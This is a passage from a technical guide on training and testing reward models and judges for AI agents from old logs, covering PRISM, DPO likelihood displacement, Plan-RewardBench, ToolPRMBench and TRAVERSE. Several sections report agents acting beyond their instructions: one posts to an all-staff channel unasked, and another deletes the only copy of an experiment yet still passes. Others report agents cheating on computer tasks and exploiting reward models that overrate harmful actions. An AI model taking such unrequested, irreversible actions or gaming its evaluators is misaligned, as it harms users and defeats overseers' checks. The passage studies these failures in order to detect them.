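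A model trained to label such steps one at a time can do well by accepting nearly all of them. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment, the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.36% of correct steps but rejected only 30.66% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B did not show this bias, rejecting 73.92% of wrong steps but accepting only 52.25% of correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a training method that starts with about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K, each with a correct and a wrong next step after the same partial solution. It trains on them with the pairwise loss, which they call step-contrastive. To get harder examples, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step at an earlier point. When solving a quadratic equation, for example, writing down the final root is wrong if the simplifications that lead to it are still missing. These hard negatives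 require no new labels and bring the total to about 220,000 pairs.

PRISM then sorts the pairs by how far the current model scores the correct step above the wrong one, and trains on the widest gaps first. It discards pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too hard to learn from reliably. Some of the discarded pairs will have bad labels, but the rest show mistakes that the training is supposed to correct.

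| Version | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Steps scored alone, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The curriculum accounts for only half a point of the improvement on the smaller dataset. The pairwise loss matters more, and the largest drop comes when PRISM combines it with the later steps. The full method also rejects three times as many correct steps as the original model. A stricter threshold would produce a similar trade-off without any training, but Agrawal and colleagues varied the threshold and found that PRISM still offered the better balance.

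Other tests are less favourable. On ProcessBench, where the model must find the first error in a solution, the combined score rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on school-level problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. When the reward models were used to train a small language model, PRISM raised its accuracy on the school-level problems from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it slightly on two harder sets.

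None of these experiments involved agents, and in agent logs, taking a later step early isn't always a mistake. Paying a refund before checking the order is a mistake, but emailing the customer before the refund instead of after it may be harmless. Treating that email as wrong would teach the model a rule that doesn't exist. A developer should use a later step as a negative only if it depends on something the agent hasn't yet done. Even then, the method teaches the model the sequence of steps and doesn't teach it to distinguish similar details, such as order numbers 4417 and 4471.

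### False positives and the best-of-N ceiling

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that accepting wrong candidates is much worse than missing good ones. Suppose a reward model simply accepts or rejects each of $N$ candidates, and the agent uses one of those it accepts. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are good and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, the share of bad candidates that the model accepts. If the model never misses a good one, then as $N$ grows the chance of ending up with a good candidate approaches

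$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.2$, this chance is 68%. Adding candidates can't raise it, because the model also accepts more bad ones. If instead the model misses some good candidates but never accepts a bad one, the chance approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that misses only slow the search.

That conclusion holds only when $\alpha$ is zero. If the model misses a share $m$ of the good candidates, the earlier formula for a judge's label errors gives a ceiling of

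$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)\alpha},$$

which also follows from a formula in the paper's own appendix. If the model misses half the good candidates, the ceiling in the example falls from 68% to 52%. Each missed candidate leaves a larger share of bad ones in the accepted set.

The ceiling therefore depends on the ratio $\alpha/(1-m)$, not on false positives alone. Applying PRISM's step-level error rates to whole candidates gives a rough illustration. With $p=0.3$, the ceiling would be 37% for the original model and 44% for PRISM. It would have been 47% if PRISM had reduced false positives without rejecting more correct steps, so the extra misses removed about a quarter of the possible gain.

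Real reward models usually give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score. The ceiling can then be higher if the top scores go mostly to good candidates, or lower if a few bad candidates get the very best scores.

### When direct preference optimisation backfires

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the agent itself on pairs. If $y^+$ is the preferred text and $y^-$ the rejected one, its loss is

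$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can fall while both of them fall.

| Text | Probability before | Probability after |
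|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 40% | 30% |
| Rejected | 30% | 5% |
| Everything else | 30% | 65% |

In this invented example with $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20 even though the agent becomes less likely to produce the preferred text. If the texts are refunds of orders 4417 and 4471, "everything else" could include a refund of a third order.

Training a model to prefer one text over a similar one can make the preferred text less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When a model represents two texts in similar ways, it is hard to change their probabilities separately, so lowering the probability of the rejected text also lowers that of the preferred one. The lost probability goes to texts that lie in the direction of the difference between the two representations, which may have little to do with what the two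 texts have in common. When they trained small models to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01.

The effect was more serious in models trained to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the requests, both texts in the pair were refusals, and a reward model determined which one was preferred. Training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Results were similar when the preferred text was chosen at random from two texts of the same type.

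Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that texts with few differences in wording cause the problem. Razin and colleagues found that this measure did not predict which pairs did the damage. A measure based on the model's internal representations did. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the vectors that the model computes while processing each text. The score is

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

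and higher values mean greater similarity. The higher the score of the training pairs, the more probability the preferred texts lost. The practical consequence is that a developer can't find the dangerous pairs by counting changed words.

One fix, Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred text becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. Others add an imitation term that directly raises that text's probability. Razin and colleagues instead removed the pairs whose two texts were most similar. This raised refusal rates more than an imitation term did, but it worked only when they kept no more than about 15% of the data.

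*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these fixes in general chat, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The paper's method, MixDPO, first uses DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings, then trains the model to imitate the preferred text in the close pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Win rate |
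|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO with an imitation term | 4.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% |
| DPO on the least similar 50% of pairs | 6.2% |
| DPO on the least similar 90% of pairs | 8.1% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% |

All the earlier fixes did worse than plain DPO. This is consistent with the refusal experiment, because in ordinary chat the probability often moves to other acceptable answers. The comparison is also imperfect because it used a DPO model that other researchers had trained and released.

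MixDPO's lead depends on the benchmark and on the rating gap that counts as close. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%. Raising the gap from 0.5 to 1 reduced its win rate in the table to 6.5%. MixDPO also defines close pairs by their ratings, not their wording. In the data that Pang and colleagues used, pairs with similar ratings tended to be less similar in wording by a standard measure. MixDPO is therefore a method for choices of nearly equal value, and its results provide little evidence about two refunds that differ by one digit and have very different consequences.

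*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how DPO measures distance from the starting model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to DPO's implied reward, which doesn't properly account for texts outside the pair, and adds a correction. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses near-matching pairs only as noisy evidence about which direction to move the model, instead of fitting them directly.

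Training a separate reward model on the same pairs changes the scores it gives the two texts but doesn't change the agent's probability of producing either one. If both scores fall but the gap between them widens, the ranking still improves. Close pairs with reliable labels are therefore safer for training a separate reward model than for DPO.

### Handling ties

Some alternatives are equally good, and many datasets handle these ties crudely. OffSeeker drops them. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains a model to rephrase negative thoughts, requires a gap of at least 0.5 between the two scores and filters out near-duplicates. These rules avoid noisy labels, but they remove the examples that show which differences don't matter. A reward model trained without ties may learn to prefer one polite closing message to another for no good reason.

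Training on ties with a target probability of one half is safer than picking a winner at random. Both give the same loss on average, but a large model can memorise the arbitrary winners. The difference matters even more in DPO, where both log ratios in the loss start at zero. A tie with a target of one half therefore produces no gradient at the start of training, while an arbitrary winner immediately raises the probability of one text relative to the other. Pang and colleagues applied DPO to 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, each with one text marked as preferred. The Llama models then scored below their starting point and the Mistral models above it, so the effect of forcing a winner isn't consistent.

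Before treating two tied runs as equal, a developer should check whether they are equally good or the label is too coarse to separate them. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) found that success labels left about 75% of comparisons tied across several agent benchmarks, and that also comparing when each run earned its reward reduced this to about 35%. The extra distinctions are useful only if earlier progress is better, and an agent can also make progress sooner by skipping a required check.

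When there are more than two candidates, a listwise method can learn from all of them at once. *TPO* (2024) does this for branching solutions, because DPO accepts only pairs and ignores how much better one solution is than another. One common listwise loss turns the grades into target shares and trains the model's scores to reproduce them:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}},\qquad \text{loss}=-\sum_i q_i\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

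where $g_i$ is the grade of candidate $i$ and $r_i$ its score. If two refund messages have a grade of 1 and a third has a grade of 0, the target shares are 42%, 42% and 16%. The loss is smallest when the first two messages have equal scores and the third scores one point lower, so the tie needs no special treatment. The grades do have to be meaningful as amounts, however. If judges can only put the messages in order, the choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, and the model will learn a gap that nobody measured.

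## Testing a reward model before it is used

With fixed records, an agent can learn to perform well even from a reward that contains no information. Training an agent on a learned reward and measuring its performance can therefore be a badly misleading test of the reward.

### Good agents from worthless rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in 17 standard offline datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained agents on the result. They measured the loss relative to the true reward on a scale from 0% to 100%. It was below 20% on 12 of the 17 tasks. These four examples are averages over three training runs:

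| Records | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, mediocre agent | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 2.5% |
| Hopping robot, mediocre agent | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |
| Running robot, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | 0% |
| Maze, trips to random places | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |

The learning algorithm is a form of the advantage-weighted imitation described earlier. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and all the weights are equal, so the agent copies the records. This works well when the records come from a competent agent, but the maze records are trips to random places, so the agent needs a real reward to learn to reach a particular goal.

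But imitation can't explain every case. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On the hopping robot, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did much better than both the recorded agent and an imitator of it, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

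The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything outside the records, so whatever reward $\tilde r$ it receives, it approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{while staying within the recorded states and actions.}$$

A recorded run of the hopping robot ends when the robot falls, so an agent has to stay upright to stay within the records for long, and staying upright is most of the task. If every way of staying within the records is good, the reward hardly matters.

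The same thing could happen at the refund desk. Suppose a supervisor stops the agent whenever it starts to pay the wrong customer, so the log of that run ends there. Suppose someone also reverses the labels by mistake, giving +1 for starting a wrong payment and −1 for completing a correct one. If a pessimistic algorithm values the missing remainder of a stopped run at −10, a wrong payment is worth −9 in total and a correct one −1. The agent therefore learns to pay the right customers even though the reward labels are reversed.

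This protection depends on the records. It weakened when they contained many kinds of behaviour, because there were then bad ways to stay within them. It also largely disappeared for the running robot, whose runs all last 1,000 steps, and wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the bias of a dataset by training on wrong rewards:

$$\text{data bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\big)},$$

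where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If $J^*$ is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 60, the bias is 2.5. If the worst gets 95, it is 20, and the dataset is nearly useless for testing a reward.

A learned reward therefore deserves credit only for what it adds to a trivial one:

$$\text{share of the possible gain}=\frac{J_{\text{learned}}-J_{\text{trivial}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

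Shin and colleagues trained an agent on the mediocre running-robot data with a reward learned from preferences. It scored 103, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained with the true reward scores 100. But an agent trained with a constant reward scores about 97, so the 103 is weak evidence that the learned reward was good. In the maze, a reward learned from 15 comparisons captured about 88% of the possible gain, which is real evidence of its quality.

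A constant reward can influence an agent that decides when to stop. A reward of +1 per step favours long runs and −1 favours short ones, so both belong among the baselines for testing a reward model.

### Plan-RewardBench

A more direct test is to give a reward model two runs and check which one it prefers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench for this purpose. It has 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents, in four families:

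| Family | Pairs | A typical worse run | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Helps with a harmful request, or refuses too late | 0.86 |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Calls a tool for no reason, or invents its result | 0.81 |
| Error recovery | 361 | Repeats a failed call without changing it | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 484 | Skips part of the task, or ignores a change in the request | 0.71 |

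About 70% of the runs are unaltered attempts by various language models, and the rest contain deliberate faults. To make a near miss, the researchers took a high-scoring run, kept all its tool calls and results, and had a language model edit the agent's text to introduce one fault, such as relying on a budget that the user had since changed. They matched many pairs for length so that a judge could not do well just by favouring longer runs.

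Language models supplied the labels, making three judgments of each run and a further comparison of each pair. The kappa values measure agreement between two people on 291 of the pairs. They suggest that most pairs have a clear answer, but they don't measure how often the benchmark's labels match it.

The evaluators included reward models that score each run separately (scalar models), reward models that write a critique of both runs, and general language models acting as judges. These are some of the accuracies, with 50% for guessing:

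| Evaluator | Average | Safety refusal | Hard multi-turn planning | Irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 69.96% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 69.6% | 75.0% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 69.2% | 58.5% | 65.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 78.4% | 47.5% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 84.8% | 45.8% | 69.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 66.5% | 56.9% | 61.4% | 65.5% |

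The other judges were DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen-Max, a small Llama model and several versions of Qwen3. The averages are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the ranking of the top judges means little. Qwen-Plus also produced some of the runs it judged. The differences between families are more informative. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than chance on the hardest planning pairs. All six scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals, and with only 51 pairs, all of these scores are consistent with guessing.

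Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs shorter than 4,000 tokens but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most for judges that read both runs together. The longest single run is just under 30,000 tokens, so inputs beyond 32,000 probably contain two runs, and there can't be many of them. On runs of more than 30 turns, the language-model judges averaged 66% and the scalar models 52%, and both groups did best on runs of 16 to 20 turns. The amount of text may therefore affect the judges' accuracy more than the number of decisions does.

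Wang and colleagues found that judges made several recurring errors. They preferred agents that made needless tool calls over agents that just answered the question. They gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent had changed nothing. If a user altered a request halfway through, some judges still rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. Judges also preferred "I lack the tools" to a refusal on safety grounds, and sometimes overlooked a harmful final step after a long series of helpful ones. An agent trained on such scores could learn to make unnecessary tool calls.

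Scores on Plan-RewardBench predict an evaluator's usefulness to some extent. The researchers had an agent make four attempts at each task in BFCL, a test of tool calling, and let different evaluators choose among them. Random choice scored 49.3, and perfect choice would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, nearly half the possible gain over random choice. The Skywork model reached 52.1, and the small Llama model, which had scored 51% on Plan-RewardBench, reached only 49.4.

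The results for newer judges come from other tests. On the long computer-use runs in *AgentHorizon* (2026), with tools to inspect each run, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 76.0%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. Without tools, GPT-5.5 got 68.6%, but tool access did not help every model. In one run, the agent posted to an all-staff channel without being asked; GPT-5.5 rejected the run, but Opus 4.7 accepted it.

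### Finding the wrong step

A reward model can choose the better of two finished runs without identifying where the worse one went wrong. ToolPRMBench tests the ability to recognize a mistake more directly, using 984 cases that each contain a history, a correct next action and a wrong one. Li and colleagues collected the wrong actions in two ways. Single-step sampling, described earlier, replaces one action in a correct run to isolate one mistake. In full-run sampling, an agent attempts the whole task, and if it fails, a language model finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. These cases are closer to real failures because the history comes from the agent's own attempt, but their labels depend on the language model finding the right step.

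| Evaluator | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO, a trained version of Qwen3-4B | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The columns are the four tool-use benchmarks that supplied the tasks. The trained model has the best average, but its training data came from two of these benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox. On the other two, it averaged 79%, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four reward models built for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, so their skill at judging steps did not transfer to tool use.

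In the BFCL column, several strong models scored below 50%, so they usually chose the action labelled wrong. Some of these cases depend on details that are easy to miss. In one, the agent had to change directory before copying files, and the rejected action named the right files but broke that rule. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also among the three models that checked the labels. They may have judged differently when they knew which action was supposed to be correct, or people may have decided many of the BFCL labels. Either way, a score well below chance is a reason to inspect the labels as well as the model.

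When used to choose among eight candidates, evaluators that had done better on ToolPRMBench generally improved the agent more. Those with an accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse.

Long runs are harder still. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) released TRAVERSE, a set of 1,423 agent runs in software engineering (SWE-bench), terminal use (TerminalBench) and biological data analysis (BixBench). Annotators marked the first mistake in each flawed run. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any solution. Agreement between two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the mistake was.

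Six recent judges tried to find the same step. The best one found it in 26.8% of flawed software runs and 32.3% of flawed terminal runs. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. On the much shorter biology runs, it found the exact step 63.2% of the time, though there were only 38 such runs.

The paper also concludes that detecting a flawed run is much easier than locating the mistake. The best judges had detection F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 69.9 on software and 88.2 on terminal use. But a rule that calls every run flawed would score 67.5 and 85.7, because flawed runs are so common in these sets. On the biology runs, the same rule would score 54, against 80 for GPT-5.5, so that judge could clearly tell some flawed runs from sound ones.

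F1 also does not show which kind of errors a judge makes. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55% of the clean software runs, so it would discard many good runs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 17%, but it missed 68% of the flawed runs and would let most bad ones through.

Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, so checking the last step isn't enough. Checking whether the run passed isn't enough either, because a safety audit by language models identified 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed. All 65 were unnecessary, and three-quarters were irreversible. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space and still passed. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

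Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the step labels, located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. Part of its training reward was the share of correct steps it accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught, so accepting every step would score zero instead of the half it would get from an average. When Scout chose among several attempts, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, though its training included runs from an earlier collection of terminal tasks that may overlap with the test. On the biology tasks, which it had never seen, success rose less, from 50.1% to 53.2%.

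### Comparing rewards directly

If a developer knows the true reward in a test environment, such as a simulated refund desk with its rules written in code, they can compare a learned reward with it directly. Comparing the raw values doesn't work, because potential-based shaping can change them without changing which actions are best. In the earlier example, $R$ and $R'$ have the same best actions, but the correlation between their four values is −0.20.

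*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that deal with this and adds a new one, PPAC.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards after removing shaping, over a chosen set of transitions | The true reward |
| DARD | The same, but only for transitions that can really happen | The true reward and a model of the environment |
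| STARC | Standardised rewards, in a framework that includes the first two | The true reward |
| TAC | The order in which the reward ranks recorded runs | Reliable rankings of runs |
| PPAC | The order in which the reward ranks a series of agents | Preferences for an optimal expert, and a way to run the agents |

TAC suits fixed records best. If two complete runs start in the same state, shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

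PPAC is meant to detect finer differences. It first trains an agent to imitate the rejected runs, and uses the preferred runs to estimate the value of each action to an expert. It then moves the agent towards the expert in stages, which in theory makes each version better than the last. Finally, it runs all the versions, scores them with the reward being tested, and calculates the rank correlation between those scores and the order in which the versions were produced. The correlation is 1 if the scores rank the versions in that order and −1 if they rank them in reverse.

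The researchers tested it on a grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door:

| Reward being tested | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| With a small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| With a large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Constant | −1.00 | −0.94 |

TAC could not distinguish the first four rewards, while PPAC ranked them sensibly. Results on a running robot were similar. But the test pairs were easy for TAC because each compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one. Pairs closer in skill might have exposed the irrelevant bonus too.

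PPAC assumes that one optimal expert produced all the preferred runs and one worse agent produced all the rejected ones. These assumptions are hard to meet with ordinary logs. The refund desk's better runs, for example, come from a mix of agents that all make mistakes. PPAC avoids training an agent on the learned reward, but it still has to run its series of agents, which requires a simulator or a live system. A high score also applies only to the behaviour that the recorded runs cover.

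### An acceptance test

Five tests cover the main ways a reward model trained on old logs can fail. They require a set of tasks not used in training.

| Test | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rewards | A simple rule or a meaningless reward does as well | The model learned a shortcut, or the test cannot detect a good reward |
| Hidden or swapped actions | The score barely changes when the action becomes wrong | The model judges the situation and ignores the action |
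| Size of gap and length | Accuracy drops to chance for close pairs or long runs | Too few close pairs in training, noisy labels, or too much text |
| Runs from a new agent | Accuracy drops, or scores are too high for one agent | The model learned the old agents' style or abilities |
| Top-scored candidates | Many of the winners are bad | The model has errors that selection will find |

**1. Comparison with trivial rewards.** The developer should compare the reward model with simple rules on recorded pairs, such as preferring the shorter run, the one with more tool calls or the one that ends with a confirmation. In Plan-RewardBench's refusal pairs, for instance, the worse run averaged 2,233 tokens and the better one 1,219, so a rule that prefers shorter runs might do well. If a sandbox is available, the developer can also train agents on the learned reward and on zero, constant, random and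 negated rewards. If all the agents perform about equally well, the test doesn't show whether the learned reward is any good, and the developer needs more varied tasks.

**2. Hide or swap the action.** Hiding the action is the weaker test because even a perfect predictor of success may lose very little accuracy without it, as in the earlier refund example. To swap the action, the developer replaces order 4417 with order 4471, leaves the history unchanged and removes everything after the action, because the recorded result would no longer match it.

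The original runs have to be part of this test. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault. None of those faults changed the reply, so the judge could not have detected them. It flagged the clean originals just as often. The useful measure is therefore

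$$\text{discrimination}=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{faulty run})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{its clean original}),$$

which was zero for this judge. When the same model saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step, it caught every fault of these four kinds and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. A few harmless edits, such as rewording a message, show whether a model is reacting to the fault or merely to the editing.

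**3. Accuracy by quality gap and length.** It helps to measure accuracy separately for pairs with small and large quality gaps, and for short and long runs, because a good average can hide a model that succeeds only on obvious pairs. Each group needs enough pairs, since the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points with 100 pairs and ±5 with 400. If people also disagree about the closest pairs, the errors there may come from the labels. Longer runs are often also harder to judge, so it helps to add harmless material to some short runs and score them again. If accuracy falls, the added length is causing the errors.

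Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a model judges single steps. *SeekJudge* (2026) tests judges on roughly 5,000 labelled steps, about 500 of them wrong. A model that accepted every step would be about 90% accurate without detecting any of the errors.

**4. Testing on an unseen agent.** The developer should leave all of one agent's runs, preferably a strong agent's, out of training and test the reward model on them. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) does this for robots with 250 runs from two agents absent from the training data, measuring how well the reward model orders the runs and separates successes from failures. A model that passes the earlier tests but fails this one has probably learned something about the agents in its training data. But if it still judges single actions correctly and only predicts success badly, the new agent may be better or worse than those agents at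 finishing the job.

Chance can also make two agents look different. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* checks for this by comparing two random runs of each task by the same agent as if they came from different agents. If a measure often shows a difference between them, it will show false differences in other comparisons too.

Tests of a judge should also count missing verdicts, because dropping those cases can make the judge look better or worse than it is. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines whether a judge's errors change from one agent version to the next. In that study, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 87.5% of the software cases. The first 15 failures by another judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell on only nine software issues.

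**5. Checking the top-scoring candidates.** The new agent produces as many candidates per task as it will in use, and people label the ones that score highest. A random sample isn't a substitute, because choosing the highest score favours candidates that the reward model overrates. Even if none of 100 top-scoring candidates is bad, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to 3.6%. Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 candidates per task shows whether the top-scoring ones get worse as the number of candidates grows, which would be a sign of over-optimisation.

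The reviewers need to see the whole run. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a judge given only the finished work passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's attempts at computer tasks. A judge that also checked the runs for cheating passed 33.3%, more than a third fewer. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) builds its whole test from search runs whose answers had already received full marks, rewriting those answers to create different faults in how they use their sources.

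If a reward model will accept or reject runs at a fixed threshold, the developer should measure its errors at that threshold. *To Jev or Not to Jev* compares judges of agents' runs by AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. A small judge, Kev-4B, had an AUROC of 0.887, 0.032 below GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But at a threshold high enough to match GPT-5.6's precision of 81.8%, it accepted only 29.3% of the successes.

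Any test set becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose or revise models. *The Right Kind of Wrong* used its 250 test runs both to report results and to decide how much training data to use for some of its reward models. Those runs can still reveal large differences, but they no longer give an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen models perform. A developer who revises a reward model after a failed test should therefore keep a second set of tasks for the final check.

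## Using the reward model and deciding when to collect new data

The harder a user searches for actions that a reward model scores highly, the more accurate the model has to be. Suppose a model gives its highest score to a harmful action that occurs in 1% of an agent's runs. The table shows how common the action could become under four uses of the model.

| Use | Runs with the harmful action | What the model has to get right |
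|---|---|---|
| Imitating the top-scoring half of the old runs | 2% | Which recorded runs are bad |
| Best-of-16 | 15% | The order of the best candidates from today's agent |
| Training a new agent on the records | Up to 100% | Every action the new agent might choose in a recorded state |
| Live reinforcement learning | Up to 100% | The same, in states that nobody recorded |

Filtering is the least risky use, because an imitator copies bad runs only about as often as they appear in its training data. Simple checks can also handle much of the filtering. *OffSeeker* discarded runs with tool errors, malformed output or wrong answers, and used a language model only to judge overall quality. With best-of-N, a developer can limit the damage by keeping N small and reading some of the selected candidates. Training an agent against the reward model removes that limit, because the agent can learn to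 take an overrated action every time. In live reinforcement learning, the agent can also find new overrated behaviour by trial and error. A reward model that passes the acceptance test with 16 candidates may therefore still be unfit for training an agent.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Pessimism reduces this risk by scoring each option at the low end of what the evidence allows. The 95% intervals for the refund desk are below.

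| First action | Runs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the order | 950 | 80% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Refund at once | 50 | 86% | 76.4% to 95.6% |
| Escalate to a human | 0 | unknown | 0% to 100% |

Refunding at once has the highest success rate, but someone who goes by the lower bound would check the order, because checking has a lower bound of 77.5% and refunding has one of 76.4%. Escalation comes last, with a lower bound of zero.

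The cautious choice agrees with the earlier comparison of easy requests, in which checking did better. This is partly luck, because lower bounds account for scarce data but not for confounding. Another 20 immediate refunds with the same success rate would reverse the ranking again, even if the agent still refunded immediately only when a request was easy.

### What theory guarantees for preferences

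Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the same idea for rewards learned from comparisons. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The usual way to find the weights is maximum likelihood, which picks those that make the recorded preferences most probable. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss does this.

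Zhu and colleagues prove that these weights become accurate for the kinds of pairs on record. But they also construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that simply maximises the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large the number of comparisons $n$. The shortfall of a pessimistic version of the agent shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Judges compare two actions with checking the order:

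| Action | Comparisons | Preferred to checking | Estimated reward difference | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 400 | 45% | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Escalate | 5 | 80% | +1.39 | −0.81 |

Maximum likelihood ranks escalation first on the strength of five comparisons. Ten thousand more comparisons of the other two actions would not change that. Even if judges in general preferred checking 60% of the time, escalation would win most of five comparisons about 32% of the time. The pessimistic choice is checking, at 0. (The bounds use a normal approximation, which is rough for five comparisons.)

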